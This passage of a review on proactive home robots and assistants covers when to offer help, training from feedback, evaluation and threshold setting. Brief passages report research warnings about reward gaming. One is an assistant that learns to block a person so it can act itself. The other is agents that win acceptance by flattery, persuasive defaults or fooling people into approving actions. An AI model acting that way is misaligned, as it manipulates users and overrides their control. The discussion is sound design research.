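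None of these results transfers directly to the mug example, because everyone in the study knew what the finished tray should look like, nobody owned the objects, and anyone could correct a wrong move in seconds. Participants also had to log every step on a tablet, which gave the robot regular pauses in which to act.

### Robots that join the conversation

*When May I Help You?* (Vitry, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Hamburg experiment that put 28 pairs of people in an escape room with NICO, a child-sized humanoid running on GPT-4o. The pairs had 45 minutes, plus an optional 15, to solve four puzzles and find a computer password. For half of them, NICO passed on scheduled hints but otherwise answered only remarks that contained its name. For the other half, it responded to everything anyone said, and after 90 seconds without an exchange it asked how they were getting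 on and whether it could help. The researchers recorded solving times and interactions, and participants rated NICO on qualities such as competence and likeability.

The proactive NICO averaged 98 interactions per session and the reactive one 29. Of the 14 pairs in each group, 13 succeeded with the reactive robot and 10 with the proactive one. Chance could easily explain this gap, since a test that counts pairs gives a p-value of about 0.33. The paper reports 0.077, close to the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance, but that figure matches a test that counts each person separately, even though partners succeed or fail together. Average ratings of the two robots didn't differ significantly either.

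Vitry and colleagues did find differences when they split the participants by experience and personality. Participants familiar with language models solved the second puzzle in about 10 minutes with the reactive robot and 15 with the proactive one, perhaps because NICO kept answering remarks that weren't meant for it. Those familiar with robots solved the third puzzle in 4 minutes with the proactive robot and 10 with the reactive one. Newcomers to robots, newcomers to escape rooms and introverts all rated the proactive robot as more competent, while extroverts and participants familiar with robots rated the reactive one as more intelligent. These differences are tentative, because the paper reports dozens of comparisons without mentioning a correction for multiple comparisons, and it counts each pair's solving time twice.

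The suggestion that newcomers like guidance while experienced users find it tiresome is still worth following up, because it goes against the common advice to start a robot off cautiously and let it do more over time. If it is right, a home robot should talk less as the months go by, even if it is also given permission to handle more things.

A robot that takes less initiative seems to bring smaller benefits and smaller harms. In *When Should Robots Speak?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Corlade (2026) had 20 pairs of students brainstorm with Pepper, a humanoid robot, for 15 minutes about ways to improve campus life. In half the sessions, Pepper spoke only when addressed. In the others, it also spoke after seven seconds of silence, after phrases like "we're stuck", when the conversation stopped producing new words, or when it had said nothing for three minutes. These triggers raised its average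 number of remarks from 7.4 to 10.6. The pairs produced 7.7 ideas instead of 5.8 but discussed each one more briefly, and they felt slightly less free (3.73 against 3.95 on a five-point scale). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest loss of autonomy.

### Whether people still feel in control

Help can also be unwelcome because it can suggest that the person isn't competent. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked US workers to imagine preparing a presentation. In one experiment with 571 people, an AI add-on helped on request, offered to help, or announced that it had already drafted some slides. Participants rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". The average threat score was 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for an offer and 2.84 for the finished draft, so offering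 to help was no less threatening than doing the work unasked. In an earlier experiment with 761 people, unrequested help from a human colleague was about as threatening as the same help from ChatGPT.

If this carries over to homes, asking first protects Ben's tea but may still hurt his pride. It may not carry over, because the participants only imagined the help, and a presentation tests professional skill in a way that washing a mug usually doesn't. Harari and Amir suggest that the same person may welcome unrequested help in areas that matter less to their self-image. But an offer to wash a mug could hurt someone who has started to find housework difficult.

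People also care who decides what the robot does. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 adults under 35 how much in control they would feel with four kinds of home robot. Compared with a robot that the user steers personally, their fitted model puts the feeling of control about 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale for a robot that works by itself after the user has taught it. The drop is 1.9 points for one that the manufacturer programs and that may start chores unasked, and 2.0 for one that a professional operates remotely. The loss therefore comes much more from somebody else being in charge than from the robot's independence, which is a good reason to let Ana and Ben write the permission record themselves. Participants also wanted more control when the stakes were higher, as in preparing a snack for a child with allergies.

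In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people used an assistive robot arm to grasp objects and felt less in control when the arm did more of the work. But people can feel in control without giving a command. *Control Without Control* (2026) reports that in one study, 11 of 15 relevant answers described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to what the person was doing. That feeling weakened when the robot delivered a bite of food too early, or when people thought they had to stay "unnaturally still". A few preferred a simple rule in which they opened their mouth to get the next bite.

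A robot can also gain trust without giving people a sense of control. In the game experiments reported in *The influence of robot autonomy on sense of control and trust*, robots that disobeyed an instruction in order to get the player a better result generally earned more trust than robots that disobeyed for no gain. Trust was unrelated to how much control players felt. A designer who measures only trust could therefore miss that someone feels pushed around in their own kitchen.

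Nearly all these results come from sessions of an hour or less, or from robots that people only imagined. People could like an offer of help at first and find it maddening after weeks of repetition. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), a robot stayed in each home for about four days and gave reminders from a plan based on the family's own ideas. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glaw, 2026), a systematic review, calls for longer studies in real settings. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends long deployments to separate novelty from lasting value and to measure the burden of alerts.

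### Finding a gap

An interruption disrupts people less when they have just finished something. While Ben types an email, he has to keep his half-written sentence in mind, and he can let go of it once he presses "send". *Assessment of Social Roles for Interruption Management* (2018) describes how people free up mental resources when a task ends, and reports advice to prefer interrupting at the ends of larger tasks. By that advice, the robot should wait until Ben closes his laptop rather than speak between two emails.

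Software can learn to spot such gaps. The survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) reports that Iqbal and Bailey had observers mark large, medium and small breaks in recordings of people working at a computer, then trained models to predict these breaks from the logged activity. On average, 69 to 87% of the predicted breaks were real, depending on their size.

The best recent field evidence also comes from software on screens. For *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 professional programmers an assistant that made 229 unrequested suggestions for improving their code over five working days. The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after they had committed a change (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). They dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task, after they had turned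 down an edit by the AI. The two situations differ in more than timing, because someone who has just rejected the AI's work has another reason to dismiss its next suggestion.

A robot has to judge from what it can see whether a person is interruptible. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018), the robot first finds the person in the camera image. It then estimates whether they are looking at the robot, to the side or down, works out the angles of their arms and shoulders, and lists nearby objects such as a phone, cup or book. A classifier uses a short sequence of these observations to label the person interruptible or not. Trained on video that two of the researchers had labelled moment by moment, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.87.

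In one study, 42 people alternated between building wooden structures and taking breaks while a robot came in to ask for help with its own building. When the robot used a classifier to decide when to interrupt, it did so less often and at better moments than when it interrupted at random. People found it more considerate, but they didn't build any faster. Some earlier researchers found a similar result in physical work. They explained that an interruption there can't cover up the task as a pop-up window does, so people can choose when to turn to it. For a home robot, good timing may matter more for goodwill than for productivity, though someone carrying a hot pan can't choose so freely when to respond.

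People often pass things that don't interest them. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for smart glasses that gives information such as bus times and prices. Before speaking, it compares successive camera frames to check that the wearer has stopped to look at something instead of walking past. It also drops any message that closely resembles a recent one. Without these two checks, it showed nearly twice as many messages, with almost no change in its F1 score. The 20 test users reviewed recordings of their own days and marked the periods when help would have been acceptable. These periods averaged 2.8 minutes, so an assistant can often wait for a better moment and still be in time.

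Suppose that interrupting Ben in the middle of an email lowers the value of an offer of help by 0.3, interrupting him after he sends it lowers the value by 0.1, and each minute of delay lowers the value by 0.02. The robot should then wait if he will finish in less than ten minutes. If his friends arrive in five minutes, the robot may have to interrupt him.

Visible difficulty is a less reliable cue for offering help than it seems. People liked Baraglia and colleagues' robot least when it waited for signs of trouble, and programmers in Kuo and colleagues' study mostly dismissed help offered after a failed edit. Science of Intelligence, a research centre, reports that a robot's feedback helped learners recover from mistakes, but that more information right after an error was not always better. If Ben has just dropped a plate, he may want the robot to bring a dustpan without talking to him.

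### Four forms of help

Forms of help differ in how much a person has to do if they don't want the help.

| Form | With Ben's mug | When it fits | How Ben declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw attention | Turn on a small light | Weak evidence and no hurry | He ignores it |
| Suggest | "I'm starting the dishwasher at ten. Your mug is still out." | Only Ben knows the answer | He ignores it or says no |
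| Prepare | Put an empty tray within his reach | He will probably want it soon | He leaves the tray empty |
| Carry out | Empty and wash the mug | Permission, strong evidence, little harm if wrong | He has to stop the robot before it pours |

Drawing attention works partly by encouraging people to ask for help. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), a study of people working alongside robots, 20 participants felt comfortable asking a robot for help and only 8 felt comfortable asking a human. One said they would ask sooner if they could see that the robot was open to helping. A light showing that the robot is free could therefore prompt Ben to ask, which is better than the robot guessing what he wants. Four participants thought a robot's help could make them more stressed or frustrated, so Ben should be able to switch the light off.

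A suggestion should contain useful information. In Yang, Xu and colleagues' study, users who compared ProAgent's messages with those from rival systems preferred concrete information, such as arrival times and discounts, to questions about whether they needed help. To answer "Do you need any help?", Ben has to stop and work out what the robot has in mind. The remark about the dishwasher gives him a fact and a deadline, which he can act on or ignore. But the users were judging information they could dismiss in a second, so their preference doesn't justify pouring out the tea without asking.

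When a robot expects a need but isn't sure enough to finish the job, it can prepare for it. While preparing, it should leave the person's own things alone. If the robot carries Ben's mug to the sink before he has finished his tea and stands there with the tap running, he may give up the tea to avoid being awkward.

Doing the whole job unasked is easiest to justify when the need is obvious and the person can't deal with it. *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) explored robotic furniture for older people. Participants welcomed unrequested help when their hands were full and in routines such as taking medication, but otherwise wanted to ask for it. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), people who imagined a robotic wall liked the idea of help that came by itself, but often preferred to start things themselves because the wall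 might misread them.

The robot can move from one form of help to the next as its evidence improves, for instance from the light to a suggestion when Ben puts his coat on. It shouldn't do so merely because he ignored the light, since he may have seen it.

### Announcing a movement

When a robot moves through a room, people need to know where it is going. Participants in the furniture study wanted the robot to ask before it moved or closed a drawer, and to explain what it was about to do and why. They worried about being surprised and about being hurt, since a drawer that closes by itself can catch somebody's fingers.

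An announcement should come early enough for the person to object. The robot might turn towards the mug, say "I'd like to take the mug behind you, passing on your left", and stay still for a few seconds before setting off slowly. The reason can be short or obvious, but the robot should state its route because Ben may be about to push his chair back. He may also plan around the robot. Baraglia and colleagues noticed that people paused until they understood what PR2 was doing and then started on something else, so a movement that people can understand quickly saves them time.

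A robot that announced every action aloud would be hard to live with. A sensible rule is to speak before entering someone's personal space, touching their belongings or doing something irreversible, and to signal other actions with a light or a visible turn. The robot should agree on a different signal beforehand with anyone who can't see or hear well.

### Refusals and ignored offers

Refusing help should take less effort than accepting it. "No", "leave it", a raised hand or a turned back should each be enough, and Ben shouldn't have to explain himself, confirm that he is sure, or use the robot's name. Corlade's participants often answered Pepper with something like "what do you mean", forgot to say "Pepper", and got no reply. That is a nuisance in a brainstorming session, but in a kitchen a robot with the same design could keep pouring Ben's tea down the sink after he shouts "stop!"

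People often don't answer an offer of help. Horvitz wanted LookOut, his email assistant, to behave like a courteous butler. If the user was too busy to respond, it waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The surer it was that the user wanted help, the longer it waited. A household robot can do the same by pausing, saying "never mind" quietly or not at all, and moving out of the way. It leaves the mug where it is, because silence isn't permission, and the light can stay on in case Ben changes his mind.

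In some emergencies, a robot has to treat silence as a reason to act, because the lack of an answer is itself a sign that something is wrong. Mutlu's lecture *AI as Design Material* gives the example of the Apple Watch, which asks a wearer who seems to have fallen whether they are all right and calls the emergency services if they don't answer within 60 seconds. A robot should act on silence only to take the few emergency actions that Ana and Ben have approved in advance.

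After a refusal, the robot has to decide how broadly the refusal applies. "Not now" means that it can try again at the next natural break. After "no", it should not bring up this mug again tonight, and it should add "never do that" to the permission record. ProAgent learns from spoken refusals and the circumstances in which users make them. When a user says they don't care about the bus timetable, it stores that preference for that stop and not for all travel information. Using such feedback cut its false alarms by 5.8%. The robot should also consider the circumstances when Ben refuses, because he may turn down an offer on Tesday while he is still drinking and be glad of the same offer on Wednesday.

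## Training an agent to hold back and to step in

A few lines of code can apply an action threshold, but the need probability has to come from a trained model. Developers usually train language models to answer requests, so the models get little practice at staying silent. To teach a robot when to leave Ben's mug alone, developers need many examples of decision moments, each with some sign of whether help was right, and every source of these has gaps.

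| Training signal | What it can teach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People accept or reject proposed help | Which offers look welcome | Needs that no offer addressed |
| Videos with marked moments | When to step in and when to stay silent | What this household wants |
| A goal hidden from the agent | How to infer a goal and share the work | Anything the designers left out of the goal |
| A simulated person who reacts | What an action or a silence leads to | How real people differ from the simulation |
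| Written principles | Rules for situations too rare to record | Facts about Ben |

### Labels from people

Much of the recent work with accept-or-reject labels builds on *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recorded what people did on their computers and had language models propose help at various points. Three annotators accepted or rejected each proposal, or chose "reject all" if nothing in the record suggested that the person needed help, and the majority decided. The third option makes it possible to score an agent for staying silent. The agent earns 1 point for making a proposal that the person would accept or for staying silent when the person needs nothing, and 0 otherwise.

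Lu and colleagues then trained a small language model to imitate the annotators, using 1,640 labelled entries. The model reached an F1 score of 92% on another 120 entries. GPT-4o, without this training, approved every unneeded offer in the test, so its judgments would have been poor training data for teaching an agent to hold back.

The agents themselves improved less. The best one reached an F1 score of 66%, up from 61% before training, and about half of its proposals were still false alarms. The researchers also let untrained models revise each draft proposal after seeing the imitation annotator's verdict. GPT-4o mostly responded by making fewer proposals. Its recall fell from 98% to 57%, while the share of its proposals that were false alarms fell only from 52% to 45%. A bare rejection doesn't show whether an offer was unneeded, badly timed or too ambitious, so the easiest way for a model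 to avoid another is probably to stop offering.

Labels that include a reason would help with this. For *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 annotators judged 8,000 responses from software agents, including decisions to do nothing. When they rejected an intervention, they marked whether it came too early or too late and whether it did too little or too much. About 61% of the rejected responses were too early or went too far. Pei and colleagues collected the labels to test agents, but developers could train on similar ones. If Ben rejects an offer as too early, the robot should learn to wait until he leaves the table. If he rejects it as excessive, the robot should learn to move the mug without emptying it. However, only one annotator judged the responses to each scenario, so one person's taste decided what counted as too early there.

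Some help is unnecessary but not a mistake. *FLUID* (2026), a paper on spoken guidance during practical tasks, separates necessary remarks from optional ones. If somebody asks "Twelve ounce right?", answering is necessary, but saying "Great" after they pour correctly is optional. *FLUID* scores only the necessary remarks. Training could likewise neither reward nor punish the optional ones, so the agent doesn't learn to treat a friendly word as a false alarm.

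An outside annotator can see that the mug is half full but doesn't know that Ben likes his tea cold. Developers can avoid relying on annotators' judgments by training on what people did themselves. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to reproduce text that people went on to write, on the assumption that they would have accepted it as a suggestion. In a kitchen, the same method would teach a robot to do whatever Ben usually does next, including jobs he would rather do himself.

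### Learning the moment from video

In October 2026, researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology described ProAgent, a system that learns from videos when to respond (Yang, Liang and colleagues, *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*). It is not the smart-glasses assistant of the same name. A small timing model, StreamingJev, processes the incoming video and repeatedly decides whether to respond or stay silent. When it decides to respond, a larger model works out what to say or do. This division lets the system keep watching while it prepares a response.

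The researchers turned 20,258 videos into 224,268 training sequences of up to 17 frames, usually one frame per second. The labelling process used each whole video, so it could work back from, say, a pot boiling over to the first signs of trouble and mark the period when a warning would have been useful. StreamingJev receives only the frames up to each decision, so it has to learn to recognise those early signs.

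The researchers counted a moment as silence only if it fell in a period they had confirmed needed no intervention. They left out every interval whose status they didn't know, and no silent sequence runs across such a gap. This is probably because a missing label doesn't prove that nobody needed help. For example, if a cooking video is labeled only for burning food, the minute when the cook looks for the salt has no label. A model trained to treat that minute as silence would learn to ignore people who can't find things. But because the doubtful intervals were left out, StreamingJev may have had little training on unclear cases, which are common in homes.

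Of the roughly two million decisions in the training data, 53% were to stay silent and 47% were to respond or to continue a response already under way. Training also gave a decision to start responding 1.5 times the weight of a decision to keep waiting. This makes it harder for the model to do well by never responding, but the data contain far more reasons to speak than an ordinary evening in Ana and Ben's flat.

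Yang, Liang and colleagues compared the system with others on 200 videos. One version of the test gave each system a stated objective, such as identifying the steps in preparing an avocado. The other gave it only a standing role with general duties, such as cooking assistant. A response counted as a match if it began during a marked interval.

| System | F1, stated objective | Unmatched responses per minute | F1, standing role | Unmatched responses per minute |
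|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingJev | 42.43% | 0.04 | 33.45% | 0.18 |
| Same model before training | 30.49% | 0.70 | 28.72% | 0.62 |
| LiveStar | 34.16% | 9.71 | 31.98% | 7.65 |
| Dispider | 10.16% | 0.90 | 1.09% | 0.05 |

With a stated objective, StreamingJev scored about six points more than its best rival. With a standing role, it led LiveStar, the nearest rival, by only 1.5 points, but LiveStar made more than 40 times as many unmatched responses. Dispider responded even less often than StreamingJev and was almost useless.

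The comparison with the untrained version best isolates the effect of training, because both versions used the same larger model to write their replies. Training raised the F1 score by 12 points when the agent had a stated objective, but by only 5 when it had a standing role. So it is easier to learn to recognize a named event than to learn which events matter to a kitchen helper, and a household robot needs something closer to the second skill.

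The system gave 0.18 unmatched responses a minute, or about eleven an hour, which would be very annoying in a real kitchen. But some of them may have been useful, because the annotations didn't mark every helpful remark. Unmatched responses were still rare enough that the low F1 scores probably come mostly from moments the system missed. Under a standing role, it gave the full expected answer in only 12% of the marked intervals on average.

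The model can also respond too early. In another test, where it was told what to watch for, it first responded within two seconds of the right time on 143 of 250 questions. It responded early on 71, late on 10 and not at all on 26.

The researchers also ran 60 cases with Reachy Mini, a small robot. Twenty called for guidance, twenty for a warning and twenty for another response to a person's needs. On average, the robot's timing was off by about 1.3 seconds for guidance and warnings and 2 seconds for the rest. For completing the required steps, it scored 0.91 on guidance, 0.89 on warnings and 0.85 on the rest, compared with 0.82, 0.83 and 0.68 for the best rival in each group. The results are strong for stepping in but are poor evidence about holding back, because every case included a moment when the robot was supposed to act.

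StreamingJev's training sequences also last only about 16 seconds. That is long enough to see a pot start to boil over, but much too short to learn that Ben often comes back for his tea after half an hour.

### A goal only the person knows

In an assistance game, a person and an agent act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) traces the idea to papers from 2014 and 2016. The two players try to maximize

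J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ]

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t^H is the person's action, a_t^R is the agent's action, R is their shared reward and γ is a discount factor. E is the average over the possible goals and courses of events. The agent can infer the goal, θ, only from what the person does.

Suppose a simulated Ben wants to finish his tea and then have a clear table. The robot loses reward if it pours the tea away early, even if Ben would have thanked it. This gives it a reason to wait, and to ask him a question when his answer would improve its next action. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) also argue in *AssistanceZero* that the method removes a reason to deceive people, because the reward depends on the person's real goal rather than their approval.

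In the test, a person and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players build things from blocks. Only the person can see the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possible plans. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or broken and lose a point for each wrong move.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training it knew so little about the goal that most of its blocks were wrong, and it mainly learned from the noisy rewards to stop building. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, and it built 3.5% of the house. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it could take those actions itself. A household robot with the same reward could learn to take the mug out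 of Ben's hands to wash it itself.

AssistanceZero, the paper's own method, separates predicting from acting. A neural network learns to predict the person's goal and next move, and a search program uses those predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. In the same test, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated person needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

This training needs a realistic simulated person. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people do. Models that only imitated people built too slowly, and their small mistakes accumulated. The best models combined imitation with planning.

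In the human study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they worked alone, with an assistant trained by imitation, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. Participants rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When somebody broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others like them.

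So an agent can learn when to help if the goal is hidden from it during training, and real people notice the difference. But everyone in the study wanted a house, nobody owned the blocks, and either player could undo a mistake by breaking the block. To train a household robot this way, designers would have to decide what the simulated Ben wants, including how much he values cold tea. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* adds that finding the best joint strategy is computationally intractable in general, so any such robot will rely on approximations.

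### Simulated people and written principles

Reinforcement learning can also use a simulated person, usually a language model playing a role, who reacts to what the agent does. The agent tries something, sees the reaction and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Designers know what the simulated person needed, so they can penalize the agent for staying silent when that person needed help. But they have to include silence among the agent's choices. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent whose training environment lacks silence and refusals learns what to say but not whether to say it.

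The reward must be designed as carefully as the simulated person. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a testing environment for software agents, a simulated user can accept a proposal, reject it or look for more information first. With leading models, the user went on to accept 25 to 30% of the proposals that had led it to look for more information. A reward that treated looking for information as rejection would penalize proposals that the user later accepted. In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), an assistant watches first-person video and can stay silent, speak, correct a mistake or declare the task finished. The environment then scores the state of the simulated world, so the assistant can't raise its score merely by pleasing the person.

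*Grounded in Reality* (2025) warns that agents trained this way often learn the simulator's quirks and do badly with real people. Its method learns from records of experts at work instead. Results also depend on the choice of simulated person. In the home-routine experiments, STREAK saved work for a scripted resident but made far more work for one played by a language model. Using many different simulated people, as *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) does, should help.

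Developers can also start from written principles. *Grounded in Reality* describes methods in which developers define qualities such as relevance, clarity and safety, then train a model on examples of preferred responses, often synthetic ones. For a household robot, the principle might be "don't empty a cup unless its owner has finished". A language model could compare two plans for a mug of tea, choose the one that leaves it alone, and repeat this for thousands of invented situations. The robot's model would then learn to match those preferences.

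This approach covers situations that are too rare to appear in videos, and Ana and Ben can read the principles and object to them. But the principle about cups doesn't help the robot tell whether Ben has finished. A vaguer one, such as "help without intruding", leaves the decision to the model that makes the comparisons, which may approve actions too readily, as GPT-4o did in Lu and colleagues' test. Training also can't guarantee how the robot will behave, so the permission record should remain a separate filter.

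### What a silent agent can't learn

A robot in a real home finds out when its offers are unwanted, but seldom when it should have helped and didn't. This is called selective feedback, and it can make a mistake permanent. Suppose the robot decides after two refusals that Ben never wants help on Tuesdays. It stops offering on Tuesdays, so it gets no evidence that he has since started working late and would welcome the help.

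More data of the same kind won't fix this, because a thousand silent Tuesdays contain no more information about Ben's wishes than one. Retraining on such a log can even make the problem worse, because it also contains the effects of the robot's earlier mistakes.

One remedy is to ask at random. The robot picks some of the evenings on which it would normally stay silent and asks anyway, recording the probability with which it did so. Tang and colleagues give a standard formula for using such records to judge a different policy:

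V(π) = (1/N) × Σ [π(a_i | h_i) / μ(a_i | h_i)] × R_i

N is the number of recorded decisions. For decision i, h_i is the information the robot had, a_i is what it did and R_i is the result. The old policy μ took that action with probability μ(a_i | h_i), and the new policy π would take it with probability π(a_i | h_i).

Suppose that on each of 200 quiet evenings the robot asks with a probability of 0.1. It asks 20 times, and Ben says yes 3 times. To estimate what would happen if it always asked, we give each answer a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, V is (10 × 3)/200 = 0.15, so Ben probably wanted help on about 30 of the 200 evenings. With only 3 yeses, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from under 10 to over 70. The simple formula also assumes that a question tonight doesn't change Ben's answer tomorrow, but he may get tired of being asked.

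If the robot never asks on quiet evenings, the old probability of asking is zero and no weighting can recover the missing answers. The robot should experiment at random only with harmless actions, which include asking about the tea but not pouring it away.

Another remedy is to find out what happens without help. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), an AI teacher reads a student's recorded solution a piece at a time and may step in once. The student has already finished the problem alone, so the researchers know whether the solution was right. They can measure how often the teacher interrupts students who would have succeeded and how often it helps those who would have failed.

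A household robot could spend its first week only watching and, like LookOut in manual mode, noting when it would have acted. It would still have to ask Ben about a few of those evenings, because he may have wanted help even when he washed the mug himself.

Yang, Liang and colleagues note that when a problem is solved after an intervention, another person or the surroundings may have solved it. For example, if the robot reminds Ben about his mug and the mug is clean in the morning, Ana may have washed it.

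### When a yes is the reward

Acceptances are easy to record, but rewarding an agent for its acceptance rate can teach it to favour offers that save little time. Suppose a robot offers 20 times to hand Ben a towel when his hands are wet. He accepts 19 times, saving ten seconds each time, or about three minutes in total. The robot also makes 20 offers to do jobs he has been putting off, such as descaling the kettle. He accepts only 8 of these, but each saves him ten minutes, or 80 minutes in total.

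Something similar happened with Copilot, GitHub's software that suggests code while programmers type. GitHub originally tuned it for the highest possible acceptance rate. The company explains in *The road to better completions* that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it also began to optimize for how many characters programmers accepted and then kept. That number rose by 20%.

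An agent can also win acceptance by influencing the person. Tang and colleagues warn that a high acceptance rate may come from easy users or persuasive defaults. A robot could learn to approach Ben when he is in a good mood, to praise his cooking first, or to say "I'll just take that, shall I?" with its gripper already on the mug. Each of these would get more yeses without making the help more useful. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly note that when agents are trained on human feedback, people can be fooled into approving unhelpful actions.

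An agent trained on whether its offers are accepted can still learn restraint if refusals count against it. Suppose an accepted offer earns 0.2 points, a refused one loses 0.8 and staying silent earns nothing. By the formula for the action threshold, the agent should then learn to make an offer only when Ben is more than 80% likely to accept it.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its suggestion model on users' acceptances and rejections. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The training seems to have removed mostly unwanted suggestions. Few robots could copy the method exactly, because Cursor learns from over 400 million requests a day, while a robot would get only about one chance a day to learn from a case like Ben's mug.

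The agent also has to recognise a refusal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system for training code suggestions, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit. That is reasonable when the user is looking at the screen. In a kitchen, Ben may not have heard the offer over the running tap, so the robot should record silence as "unknown", much as the Harbin researchers excluded unknown intervals. When he does accept help, the robot should sometimes ask him a day later whether he was glad of it.

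### Setting the threshold after training

A trained model scores each decision moment, but designers still have to choose the score at which the agent acts. They should choose it using new data that include the long stretches when nobody needs anything. Suppose they collect 1,000 decision moments, 50 of which call for help, and set a penalty of 1 for a missed intervention and 2 for a wrongful one.

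| Setting | Needs met | Missed interventions | Wrongful interventions | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 40 | 10 | 95 | 10 + 190 = 200 |
| Strict | 25 | 25 | 10 | 25 + 20 = 45 |
| Never act | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

With the loose setting, the robot meets 80% of the needs but does four times as badly as a robot that never moves. With the strict setting, it misses half of the needs but does slightly better than a robot that never moves. Switching from strict to loose would meet 15 more needs but cause 85 more wrongful interventions.

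With these penalties, an agent does better than inaction only if more than two-thirds of its interventions are right, because each wrong one cancels two right ones. The formula for the action threshold gives the same two-thirds. The strict setting is right 25 times out of 35, or 71%, and the loose one 40 times out of 135, or 30%. The loose setting's F1 score is 43%, about the same as StreamingJev's with a stated objective. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the example shows that a designer can't tell from an F1 score alone whether an agent does better than inaction.

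The best setting also depends on the action. If the robot only turns on a small light, a wrongful intervention might have a penalty of 0.1. The total penalty is then 19.5 for the loose setting and 26 for the strict one, so the loose one is better. If the robot pours away tea and each wrongful intervention has a penalty of 3, the strict setting totals 55, and the robot should leave the mug alone until it has a better model.

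Ten wrongful interventions is a small count to rely on. If the next 1,000 moments produced 13 instead, the strict setting would total 51 and do worse than inaction. A designer who tries dozens of thresholds and keeps the best one will also tend to pick one that did well partly by chance, so the chosen threshold needs a further test on moments that weren't used to choose it.

A model trained on too many positive examples gives scores that are too high. Suppose help was needed in half of the training examples, and the model gives the mug a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If help is needed in only 5% of moments in the flat, the odds before seeing any evidence are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are then 9 to 19, a probability of about 0.32. For the corrected probability to reach two-thirds, the original score would have to be above 0.97. This correction assumes that moments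 when help is needed look the same in the flat as in the training data, and that moments when it isn't needed do too. Ben's habit of leaving half his tea for later could easily break that assumption, so the robot should check its threshold against his answers before it washes anything without asking.

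## Testing for too much and too little initiative

To find out whether the robot is ready for Ana and Ben's flat, testers could put a half-full mug on the table on a hundred evenings and count how often the robot washes it. But the count means little unless they also know what Ben wanted each time. The test needs some evenings when he has gone to bed and others when he has only gone to answer the door. These should look so alike at first that the robot can pass only by finding out where Ben has gone.

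### Cases that look alike

Some tests include no cases where the agent should stay silent. Tang and colleagues point out that all 1,000 cases in PROBE, which tests agents that search office documents for problems, contain a problem to find. An agent can do well on PROBE without ever recognising that nothing is wrong.

Most of the time, nobody in a home needs help, so a tester should include long uneventful stretches. These will catch a robot that keeps interfering, but most are easy to pass. To get harder cases, the tester can take a scene in which the robot should help and change one detail so that it should not.

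| Scene | Help is right | Silence is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ben leaves a half-full mug and walks out of the kitchen | He brushes his teeth and goes to bed | He signs for a parcel at the door |
| An empty mug stands by the sink | It is Ben's, and he lets the robot wash his mugs | A guest brought it |
| Ben puts on his coat and his phone is still on the table | He is leaving for work | He is taking the bins out |

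In *ProAct*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) built ProActBench, a small test of this kind for a humanoid robot that talks and gestures. They recorded 30 scenes in which the robot should step in, for example to warn somebody about a hot kettle. They then made 10 traps by changing some of those scenes as little as possible. In one trap, a person stands up to fetch water, not to leave. In another, the sad story is the plot of a film. The researchers played each recording to the robot's decision system three times.

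The system's precision was 0.878 and its recall 0.800, but it acted in 10 of the 30 trap replays. Precision was still high because three-quarters of the cases called for action, so the system had few chances to act when it shouldn't have. The only one of the ten pairs it got right every time contrasted a meeting that called for a reminder with the same meeting after somebody had cancelled it. It did worst with a person who was quiet because they were thinking and with a visitor who already knew their way around.

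Zhang and colleagues also gave the same evidence to GPT-5.1 and let it decide directly. Its precision was 0.6 and its recall 0.5. These figures imply that it acted in all 30 trap replays and missed half of the real needs, which is worse than acting at random half the time. Ten traps from one laboratory can't establish an error rate for homes, but they were enough to show that the model reacts to surface cues.

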